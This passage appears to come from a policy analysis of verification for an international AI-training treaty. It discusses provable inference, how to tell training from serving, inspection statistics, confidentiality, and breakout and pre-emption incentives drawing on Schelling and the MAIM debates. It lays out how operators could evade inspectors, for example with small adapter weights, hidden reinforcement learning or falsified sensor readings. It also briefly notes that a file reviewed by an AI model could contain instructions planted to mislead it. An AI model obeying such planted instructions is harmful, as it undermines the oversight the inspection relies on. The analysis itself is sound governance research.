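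The tests used Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. On one H100, FlashProve generated proofs for about 110 tokens a second. A proof for a 1,024-token request was about 19 megabytes and took 17 seconds to check with 24 processor threads. According to Anthropic's report, as described in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026, in Spanish), an earlier system needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model.

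Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports that generating the proofs took more accelerator time than simply running the model, about 72 times as much across the runs and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. The comparison was with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, on eight H100s.

Random sampling would make this affordable. If inspectors demanded a proof for one request in 10,000, an overhead of 95 times would add only about 1% to the cost of serving. The more serious obstacles are technical:

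- FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, far fewer than a long conversation or a large document.
- It works only with mixture-of-experts models, which use part of their weights for each token.
- The proof covers a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers and always gives the same answer to the same question. Commercial services usually calculate with decimals and choose words partly at random, so their replies may differ from the ones FlashProve can prove.
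- It hides the weights but not the model's architecture, and the time needed to generate a proof might leak information about the weights.

Anthropic also does not guarantee that its paper, its formally checked protocol and the running code all match, according to Help Net Security.

A valid FlashProve proof connects one reply to one set of weights. For a limit on training, the main gap is that the proof does not show how much computation produced those weights or what else the accelerators did that day. An operator could prove every reply from its chatbot while training a forbidden model on the next rack. A proof of a training run would have to cover the calculation of corrections and every change to the weights, which FlashProve does not attempt.

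### Training, serving and reinforcement learning

If a treaty limits training but not serving, inspectors must be able to tell the two apart. Reinforcement learning makes this difficult. In this form of training, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. While the model is producing attempts, the accelerators do the same calculations as when it answers users.

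| Evidence | Serving users | Ordinary training | Generating attempts for reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Fixed for days or months | Change at every step | Replaced at intervals |
| Memory | Weights and conversations | Also corrections and averages | Weights and attempts |
| Traffic between units | Light | Very heavy | Light, apart from new weights |
| Where the output goes | Users | Stays in the run | A scoring program and the training cluster |

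The unit that generates attempts can therefore pass almost every test for serving. To identify it, inspectors would have to notice that its weights keep changing or find out where its output goes, and a single freeze can't reliably show either. Comparing the weights in memory with a registered hash would help. If they match a registered, finished model, the unit was not generating attempts with a newer version at that moment.

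Generation can account for most of the computation. By the earlier rule of thumb, generating a token takes about 2 × N FLOP and training on it takes 6 × N, where N is the number of weights. Suppose the model makes ten attempts of equal length at each task and trains on only one of them. For every token used in training, generation takes 20 × N FLOP and training takes 6 × N. If the treaty ignored generation, a project of 10^26 FLOP would count as only 2.3 × 10^25, and the operator could do more than four times as much computation as the parties intended.

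Counting every generated token would have the opposite problem. A company may sell access to a finished model, and a customer may use the answers to train another one. The seller's units would be serving a registered model, with nothing suspicious in memory. Inspectors could discover that the answers were used for training only from the customer's training data, so the treaty should probably count generated data towards the training run that uses it.

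The treaty could require every job to match something the operator registered, so that inspectors wouldn't have to determine whether the job is training. The system overview's examples of possible rules include commitments to every checkpoint and a list of approved models that covers all use, even inside the company. Unregistered weights would then be a violation regardless of what the chips were doing with them. Inspectors would compare hashes, which is much easier than interpreting unfamiliar code. But developers create and discard thousands of experimental models, so small experiments would need an exemption, and a violator might try to fit a larger project into it.

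Developers could also get around registration by training a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour, while leaving the original weights alone. The original weights would still match the registered hash, so inspectors would have to account for everything in memory, not just the largest file.

Network limits could slow hidden reinforcement learning. A unit that generates attempts needs new weights from time to time, and a full set for a trillion-weight model is 2 terabytes. Sending that at 100 megabytes a second would take more than five hours, and the transfer would look unusual in the records of a unit that supposedly serves the same chatbot for months. A violator could update less often or send only small changes, but the training would suffer somewhat.

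Power and temperature readings are less reliable. The system overview mentions a demonstration in which Hausenloy and Li used an AI model to classify jobs as training or serving from readings such as power, memory use and temperature. An honest operator's jobs probably have recognisable patterns, but a violator could rearrange its calculations to imitate another pattern. It could also falsify any reading from its own chips.

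Shavit's transcripts are also harder to use with reinforcement learning, because the model creates much of the data during training, whereas an operator can commit to a fixed collection of text before training begins. The operator might partly solve this by committing to the starting weights, the tasks, the scoring program and the random seeds, so that inspectors could regenerate a few attempts. This would require the operator's software to give exactly the same output each time.

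Accelerators also do scientific work such as climate modelling, and Shavit found no simple way to distinguish this work from AI training. Until someone finds one, he expects part of the hardware will have to stay exempt from snapshots. The guarantee then covers only the chips the operator allows inspectors to monitor.

### False alarms and disputed findings

An honest operator can fail a recomputation because computers round their results. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, adds the second 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. Accelerators keep more digits, but they add millions of numbers in an order that can vary from run to run, and the resulting small differences accumulate during training.

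Inspectors can allow for these differences or remove them. Allowing for them requires a tolerance, which can let a violator hide something if it is too generous and produces false alarms if it is too strict. The system overview recommends removing them. Operators would avoid calculations whose order depends on chance and would record the chip type, exact weights, software versions, division of work among chips and batch size (the number of requests processed together). Only the batch size changes while a model is serving users, so the extra record would be small.

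Faulty chips, stray radiation or software errors will still cause some mismatches. Suppose an honest record fails to match by chance one time in 1,000, and inspectors recompute 1,000 records from a facility. They should expect one failure even if the operator has done nothing wrong. If they raised an alarm only after five failures, an honest facility would trigger it in about one check in 270. A facility that had falsified 1% of its records would trigger it more than 98% of the time.

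The parties could agree on such a threshold in advance, as the United States and Russia did for neutron counts. It should apply only to answers that differ slightly. If the operator cannot produce a record, the check fails outright, and a single large unregistered model in memory justifies an investigation. The calculation assumes that failures are independent, but a software error could cause hundreds of failures at once. Inspectors should repeat failed checks on different hardware and look for a common cause before counting them separately.

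Inspectors' secret tests would make disputes harder to settle. Shavit expects inspectors to build up undisclosed tests, as the IAEA does, so that violators cannot prepare for them. But an operator accused based on a secret test could not check whether the test was sound, and a third government would have to trust the inspectors. Secret tests are probably best used to choose which records to examine more closely, and formal findings should then rest on tests that both sides know.

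The inspected government might also claim that inspectors planted the evidence. Both sides can guard against this by making the memory copy together, hashing it immediately and each keeping the hash. They should keep the whole copy until they settle the dispute, since a later test may explain an anomaly that looked like cheating.

### Keeping weights, customer data and methods secret

A complete memory copy would be valuable to a rival. It could contain the weights of an unreleased model, customers' private messages, and code that reveals how the company trains its systems. Hashes protect this information until inspectors ask for the data behind them. The data must then be kept somewhere inspectors can run tests but can't take anything away.

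The isolated computers described in the system overview would stay inside the operator's building and, by default, release only a minimal result. Nuclear inspectors have used the same principle. A system called CIVET analysed radiation from a warhead and gave inspectors only a yes-or-no answer, so they could confirm what the object was without learning its design. Checking an AI job requires far more complicated machines, with more places to hide a flaw. Arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states can both trust, and according to the system overview, they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

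Limits on outgoing data protect model weights better than they protect ideas. A hidden channel that leaks 1,000 bits a second would take about 500 years to leak the 2 terabytes of weights in a trillion-weight model, but about 40 seconds to leak a 5,000-character description of a new training method. Inspectors could also remember something they saw on a screen. The room would therefore need much stricter protection than the data centre around it, which is feasible if it contains only a few racks.

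A deliberate malfunction can leak information. If the inspecting side's computer can force an error when it detects a certain fact, each error reveals one bit. The parties would need to agree on how many errors to allow before they stop and investigate the equipment.

Deciding whether a use is forbidden may also require understanding customers' private messages. The system overview describes a protocol in which an AI model reads private files and may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". That keeps most of the content private, but a file could contain instructions designed to mislead the AI model. A dispute about a "false" answer could also force the operator to reveal the messages. If the limit covers only training, inspectors could avoid most of these problems by checking weights and computation instead of reading conversations.

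Inspectors should examine only what each question requires. They don't need memory contents to confirm that the declared chips are present, and Shavit notes that operators could remove storage and other sensitive parts before sending a chip to a neutral site. Inspectors need hashes and an account of the remaining memory to confirm that a unit was serving a registered model. Only an unexplained result should require a rerun or a look at the training settings. Once both sides have signed the release, Amodo Design's method could help show that the examination machines retain no data, though wiping their disks might take a day.

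## Whether surprise inspections provoke pre-emptive moves

The better an examination works, the more reason a violator has to act before inspectors arrive. It might respond with a breakout, which means abandoning the limit, openly or secretly, to gain an advantage before others can react. The argument that surprise inspections are dangerous runs as follows:

1. A violator expects an inspection to expose it.
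2. Exposure would cost it the advantage it hoped to gain.
3. Acting first could preserve that advantage.
4. An inspection may therefore trigger the breakout that inspectors hoped to prevent.

A government that is complying might also act first if it mistakes a freeze for an attack or fears that its rival is about to break out of the agreement.

### The hours after an unlucky draw

How likely a violator thinks it is to be caught depends on whether inspectors have just selected its facility. The difference can be seen in the earlier formula for the expected value of cheating, where G is the gain from an undetected violation and L is the loss if inspectors detect it.

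Suppose L is 1.5 times G, and a violator using one facility of the reference case has five months of its run left. With five visits a month, its chance of exposure is 23% and carrying on is worth 0.43 × G, so it would break out only if breaking out were worth more than that. If the draw then selects its facility, and examinations succeed nine times out of ten, the value of carrying on falls to −1.25 × G. The violator could then prefer a breakout even if it expected to lose more by it than it had hoped to gain from the run.

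If a violator uses only one facility, the monthly draw will rarely select it, and in most months the violator learns that it is safe until the next draw. A violator using ten facilities for a one-month training run is much more likely to have one of them selected during that month.

Weak examinations reduce the temptation to break out. If they succeed only half the time, carrying on after selection is worth −0.25 × G, and a violator that trusts its concealment might prefer to bluff, because a breakout would certainly reveal what inspectors might have missed. Reliable examinations therefore discourage governments from starting a violation but give a government that has already started a stronger incentive to break out.

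A challenge inspection is more alarming to a violator than a random one, because it has to assume that its rival already has evidence and may be preparing a response.

### Penalties that leave no way back

The penalty that satisfies the deterrence condition also gives a violator a motive to act first. If L were ten times G, carrying on after being selected for inspection would be worth −8.9 × G. Few governments would start a violation facing that loss, but one that had already started would have little to lose by acting first.

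The treaty could offer a smaller penalty to a party that stops its run and admits the violation as soon as inspectors select its facility. If that penalty were half of G, confessing would be better for the violator than waiting or attempting a breakout with a larger expected loss. But the smaller penalty would also make cheating more attractive, because a violator could start a run and confess only if its facility was selected. To deter that plan, the detection probability would have to exceed 67% instead of 40%, which takes 11 visits a month instead of five.

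Exposure also does a violator little harm if other governments do nothing. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* raises this doubt about the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China could each destroy the other's data centres after a violation. A government that used this power would lose its own data centres too, and the violator might already have copied its model elsewhere, so the government might decide to race instead. A violator that expected this would have no need to make a pre-emptive move, but also no reason to comply.

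### Four ways to act first

| Move | What the violator might keep | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying evidence | Its secret, and any copy of the weights stored elsewhere | Missing records count as a failed check |
| Rushing the run | A model that was almost finished | One day adds very little work |
| Refusing inspectors | Time to finish the run, perhaps with more facilities | Refusal alerts the rival at once |
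| Attacking the rival's facilities | A lead that the rival cannot quickly close | Retaliation and perhaps war |

Destroying evidence is the most likely pre-emptive move because it takes seconds and doesn't commit the violator to any further action. It may prevent an inspection from finding the violation, but it doesn't change the balance of power between the two countries.

An operator usually gains little by rushing to finish a forbidden run before an inspection. Suppose the run uses ten linked facilities for 29 days and inspectors give 24 hours' notice. If the operator ignores the freeze and keeps computing until the inspectors arrive, it completes another 1/29 of the run, or about 3%. That finishes the model only if the notice arrives on the last day. For a run of 290 days in one facility, the extra day adds about 0.3%. The last 3% of a run usually adds little to a model's ability, although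 the final adjustments can bring a noticeable improvement.

The violator would gain more by spending the day copying the model than by training it further. An ordinary connection of 100 megabytes a second could transfer the weights of a trillion-parameter model in less than six hours, though the full checkpoint needed to resume training would take about 39 hours. It is therefore more important for a freeze to stop outgoing data at the moment of notice than to prevent the last day of training.

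Refusing inspectors gives a violator much more time, but its rival learns immediately that something is wrong. Whether refusal is worthwhile depends on how quickly the violator can finish the training run using all its computing power.

### How fast a breakout could be

After inspectors have frozen five facilities, the reference case has 95 left. If perfectly linked, they would perform 10^26 FLOP in

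10^26 ÷ (95 × 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.6 × 10^5 seconds, or about three days

But the 95 facilities belong to two rival governments. The side with 60 facilities would need 4.8 days if it used all of them, or 5.1 days if it left its three frozen facilities idle. The side with 40 would need 7.2 days using all of them. The freeze therefore barely slows an open breakout.

In practice the run would take longer, mainly because the sites have to exchange data. Suppose 95 facilities train a trillion-weight model on 60 million tokens per step. At six FLOP per weight per token, each step takes 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP, which the facilities perform in about one second. Each site then has to share about 2 terabytes of corrections to the weights, which takes 20 seconds over a fast long-distance link of 100 gigabytes a second. The accelerators would spend most of their time waiting, and the run's 280,000 steps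 would take about 67 days instead of three.

Developers can let each site train its own copy of the model and combine the copies less often. If they combine them every 100 steps, the same run would take a little under four days. But the copies diverge in between, so the model may learn less from each token and need more computation to reach the same ability.

A larger run also breaks down more often. If each accelerator failed once in ten years on average, a run on 950,000 of them would have a failure about every five and a half minutes, so it would need software that replaces failed machines without stopping the others. The operator would also have to distribute the training data, adapt the run to different kinds of hardware and shut down the services that normally use the accelerators.

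A government could prepare all this, and test it under the pretext of a legal project, before inspectors selected anything. An inspection therefore seems more likely to hasten a prepared breakout than to cause an improvised one.

The value of going first also depends on how quickly the rival follows. Suppose both governments want to train a model with 10^27 FLOP, and the one with 60 facilities breaks out a week before the other responds. With perfect links, the first finishes 48 days after it breaks out and the second finishes on day 79. Of that 31-day lead, 24 days come from having more hardware and only seven from starting first. Unless a week's lead is decisive, a government gains little by acting before an inspection.

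### Permitted computing as dry tinder

Forethought argues that a week could be decisive if the parties keep building data centres during a pause. Under Plan A, governments would restrict improvements in AI software while the amount of computing hardware grew about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the agreement then collapsed, all that hardware could go towards an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly design more capable ones.

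The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power makes such an explosion about five times faster. A hundredfold increase would make it 25 times faster, so a process that would otherwise take a year would take two weeks in 2033. A further hundredfold increase would make it about 600 times faster in total, so the same process would take less than a day in 2040. Each government would know that its rival could win within days, so each would be tempted to move first. This estimate is uncertain, and more computing power may not speed up AI research that much.

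A fixed cap on training has a similar weakness, because operators could exceed it faster as the stock of legal hardware grows. With ten million accelerators instead of the reference case's one million, perfectly linked facilities would need only seven hours to exceed it. An operator could use idle accelerators for a breakout immediately and could also redirect those serving users, though customers would lose the service.

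One solution is to limit hardware as well as training. Forethought leans towards starting with a pause on chips and letting software improve slowly, because governments can later permit more data centres but would hesitate to destroy existing ones. It concedes that better software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and that making AI more capable through more computing power is probably safer than doing so through better software.

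The parties could also limit the connections between facilities. If these carried only 100 megabytes a second, the linked training run would take nearly two years even if the facilities exchanged data only once every 100 steps, and a violator would finish sooner in a single facility. It could install faster cables after breaking out, but that would take time, and other governments might notice the work.

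### Reciprocal fear

People asked a similar question about nuclear attack during the Cold War. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational players could reason their way into a war that neither wanted. The paper became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), which gives the example of a householder who meets a burglar at night. Both have guns, and both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot in self-defence.

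In Schelling's model, peace is worth 1 to each side. A successful surprise attack is worth h to the attacker and −h to the victim, and both get 0 if they attack together. Let P be the chance that the other side attacks even though it has no good reason to, perhaps by mistake. A side that attacks first can expect

(1 − P) × h

while a side that waits can expect

(1 − P) − P × h

Attacking is better if P is greater than 1 − h. If h is 0.5, a government would have to think an unprovoked attack more likely than not for attacking to be the better choice. If h is 0.95, any risk above 5% would be enough.

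When two players calculate in this way, the result is all or nothing, and fear of the other's fear doesn't gradually raise the danger. If the basic risk is below the threshold for both sides, neither has a reason to attack or to worry about what the other fears. If the risk is above the threshold for one side, that side attacks, and the other side, knowing this, attacks too.

Fear of attack can make an attack more likely when governments depend on imperfect warnings. A radar operator can mistake an aircraft for a seagull or a seagull for an aircraft, and any rule that reduces one error increases the other. A government that becomes more afraid of attack may demand less evidence before responding. That makes an accidental attack on its rival more likely, so the rival lowers its own standard of evidence. Depending on how strongly each side reacts to the other, the risk either settles at a higher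 level or keeps rising as both sides lower their standards further.

If a victory is worth more than peace (h above 1), the basic model has no stable solution. But if an attack achieves surprise only with probability Q, the threshold becomes 1 − Q × h. With h = 1.2 and Q = 0.5, both sides can safely wait as long as the risk of an unprovoked attack is below 40%. Schelling concludes that a government can benefit from visibly reducing its own ability to surprise its rival, even at its own expense. He compares this to two distrustful partners who each put a padlock on their shared vault, and says that if one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

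### How a compliant government could misread a freeze

A government that has nothing to hide could still respond badly to a freeze. Suppose 30 of its 60 facilities stop within a few minutes. If the government thinks that each month there is a one in 1,000 chance that its rival would disable them as the first step of an attack, and a one in 100 chance that a software fault would do the same, then the chance that this is an attack is about 9%. In Schelling's model, a government with h = 0.5 would wait, but one with h = 0.95 would strike.

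The inspection system could increase this danger if either side could remotely shut down the whole stock of chips. A frightened government might act before finding out whether a mass shutdown was an inspection, a fault or an attack. The host can recognise a genuine freeze more easily by checking it against the random draw.

Inspections may also help a rival choose targets. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, data centres may increasingly attract adversaries that want to harm their rivals. The location of a large data centre is seldom secret, but inspectors could learn which power line or cooling pump it depends on, or which building supports military work. Access that proves compliance can therefore expose weaknesses for an adversary to exploit in a later crisis. Research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, cited in War on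 the Rocks, attributes the rarity of arms control partly to such risks.

Inspections could reveal a temporary weakness that a rival could exploit. Schelling recalls that hurricane winds once immobilised many of the B-36 bombers on which American nuclear retaliation then depended. A rival that knew the exact dates could have timed an attack to match. Similarly, if inspectors reported that half a country's accelerators were down for repairs, its rival would learn when the country would find it hardest to challenge a lead. Inspectors should therefore avoid compiling real-time data on the whole country's capacity.

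### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists expect governments to attack each other's AI projects with or without inspections. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). According to the summary in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), no superpower would let a rival turn an AI lead into permanent dominance, and it would probably threaten to sabotage the rival's project first. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the right stabilising measures could make this threat deter both sides.

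The possible attacks escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then physical strikes, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. If governments responded to violations this way, being caught would harm a violator much more than a trade sanction would. The violator would have a stronger reason to comply, but also a stronger reason to hide or strike first.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that the MAIM proposal lacks a red line that other governments can monitor. Hendrycks suggests thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research as one possible red line. MIRI objects that a rival might notice this too late, and that a developer could approach it in steps too small to justify an attack. MIRI also argues that it is circular to claim that a state could win the right to inspect by threatening sabotage, because the state would have to threaten a response to violations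 it could not detect until it had that right.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe than the proposal assumes. Wildeford adds in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that governments may struggle to identify the saboteur or be unable to retaliate. Lonergan (2025) presents MAIM in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* as an example of the hype about military AI and notes that others are more cautious.

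Random inspections would solve part of the observation problem. An agreement would give both sides access without a threat, and a rule requiring operators to declare large training runs is easier to check than a rule about dangerous abilities. MIRI likewise recommends setting red lines at earlier stages, such as when chips are made or concentrated in data centres.

Sabotage may also achieve less than its advocates hope. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. If an attack disabled 11% of the 60 facilities, the ideal breakout would take 5.4 days instead of 4.8. MIRI also reports on war games in which the American and Chinese sides regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but stopped neither. A few war games are limited evidence, but they suggest that a government has less to gain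 from striking first than it would if sabotage could stop a rival's project.

The danger of pre-emption is greater when sabotage would succeed. Plan A deliberately places each power's data centres where the other can destroy them, an arrangement called mutually assured compute destruction. Friedman objects that this could encourage a government to seize or destroy the other's data centres in a false alarm. Schelling's analysis supports the objection, because mutual deterrence is stable only if neither side can strike first and destroy the other's ability to retaliate.

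Another weakness, according to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, is that AI experts might disagree about whether a project has become dangerous, whereas radar can detect a missile launch. A government could also destroy its rival's computing for reasons unrelated to danger, for example because its own economy depended less on AI.

### Reducing the incentive to act first

A cap on simultaneous freezes would address the compliant government's fear of a disabling attack. The treaty could bar inspectors from freezing more than 5% of either side's declared capacity at once. Inspectors could then freeze at most three of the first side's 60 facilities and two of the second side's 40. Any larger shutdown would have to be a fault or a hostile act, and the parties could investigate it as such. In Schelling's terms, the cap lowers Q because neither government could use an inspection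 to disable its rival.

The cap need not reduce detection. If each freeze lasts 48 hours, inspectors can carry out up to 75 in a 30-day month with five running at a time, far more than the higher rate of 20 visits requires. The cap has to include challenge inspections, and it should count computing capacity instead of buildings, or one freeze could stop a disproportionately large facility. The cap does little to change a violator's reasoning, since a violator fears what inspectors will find more than how many facilities they stop.

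Reciprocal draws, which freeze facilities on both sides on the same day, would prevent a freeze from changing the balance of computing power and giving either side a temporary advantage to exploit. If inspectors freeze three of one side's 60 facilities and two of the other's 40, 57 and 38 keep working, and the ratio stays at 1.5 to 1. But if one government reported a technical problem, the other might release its own facilities in response, and one fault could end both sets of inspections. The parties should agree on a short grace period before either side releases its facilities.

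Routine inspections help governments recognise what a normal freeze looks like. After a year with 60 inspections, another notice would be less likely to cause panic. Routine inspections also weaken the case for acting first to preserve an advantage, because inspectors catch violators earlier, when they have less of a model to save. Among one-facility runs caught within ten months, detection comes on average in the fifth month with five visits a month, and shortly before the end of the fourth month with 20. But more visits also make exposure more likely, so a government that has already begun to cheat may hurry.

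**Agreed responses to refusal** can make a breakout less rewarding. AI Frontiers suggests that a government could answer refused or revoked access with export controls, sabotage of key suppliers or cyberattacks on training runs. A treaty should put milder measures first and attach deadlines to them. For example:

1. The host has 12 hours to explain the refusal and offer another time.
2. After 24 hours, the inspecting government may choose two more facilities to freeze, within the cap.
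3. After three days, both governments' leaders hold a call, and chip exports to the host stop.
4. After a week, the other side may exceed the training limit until the host admits inspectors.

Because of the last step, a violator would know that it would face competition. The critique of Plan A argues that the scenario leaves governments to shout and threaten until they agree or destroy each other's computing. With a set of deadlines, governments would have other steps to take first.

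Sanctions may take months to hurt, while a well-prepared breakout might take a week. Governments therefore have good reason to restrict links between facilities before a dispute begins, since this would slow the fastest possible breakout and leave more time for milder steps. Forethought considers letting reliable AI systems bomb data centres automatically after a violation, without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then start a war before anyone could correct it.

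A communication channel would mainly help compliant governments. The United States and China have already announced one for AI incidents, and they could use it to confirm a random draw, report a fault or deny responsibility for a shutdown. Assurances alone may not be enough in a crisis. Schelling distinguishes between a system that discovers the guilty and one that lets the innocent prove their innocence. To prove its innocence, a government needs a way to offer evidence that its rival can check.

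He recommends building more inspection capacity than normal work requires, so that both sides can expand inspections at short notice. In an AI treaty, each government could keep a spare team in the other's country. If 30 facilities stopped without explanation, the government suspected of attacking them could open its control room to that team. A government accused of a breakout could invite inspectors to any facility its rival chose. This reduces the risk of a mistaken strike, but a government that is really breaking out could use the inspections to stall until its training run is finished.
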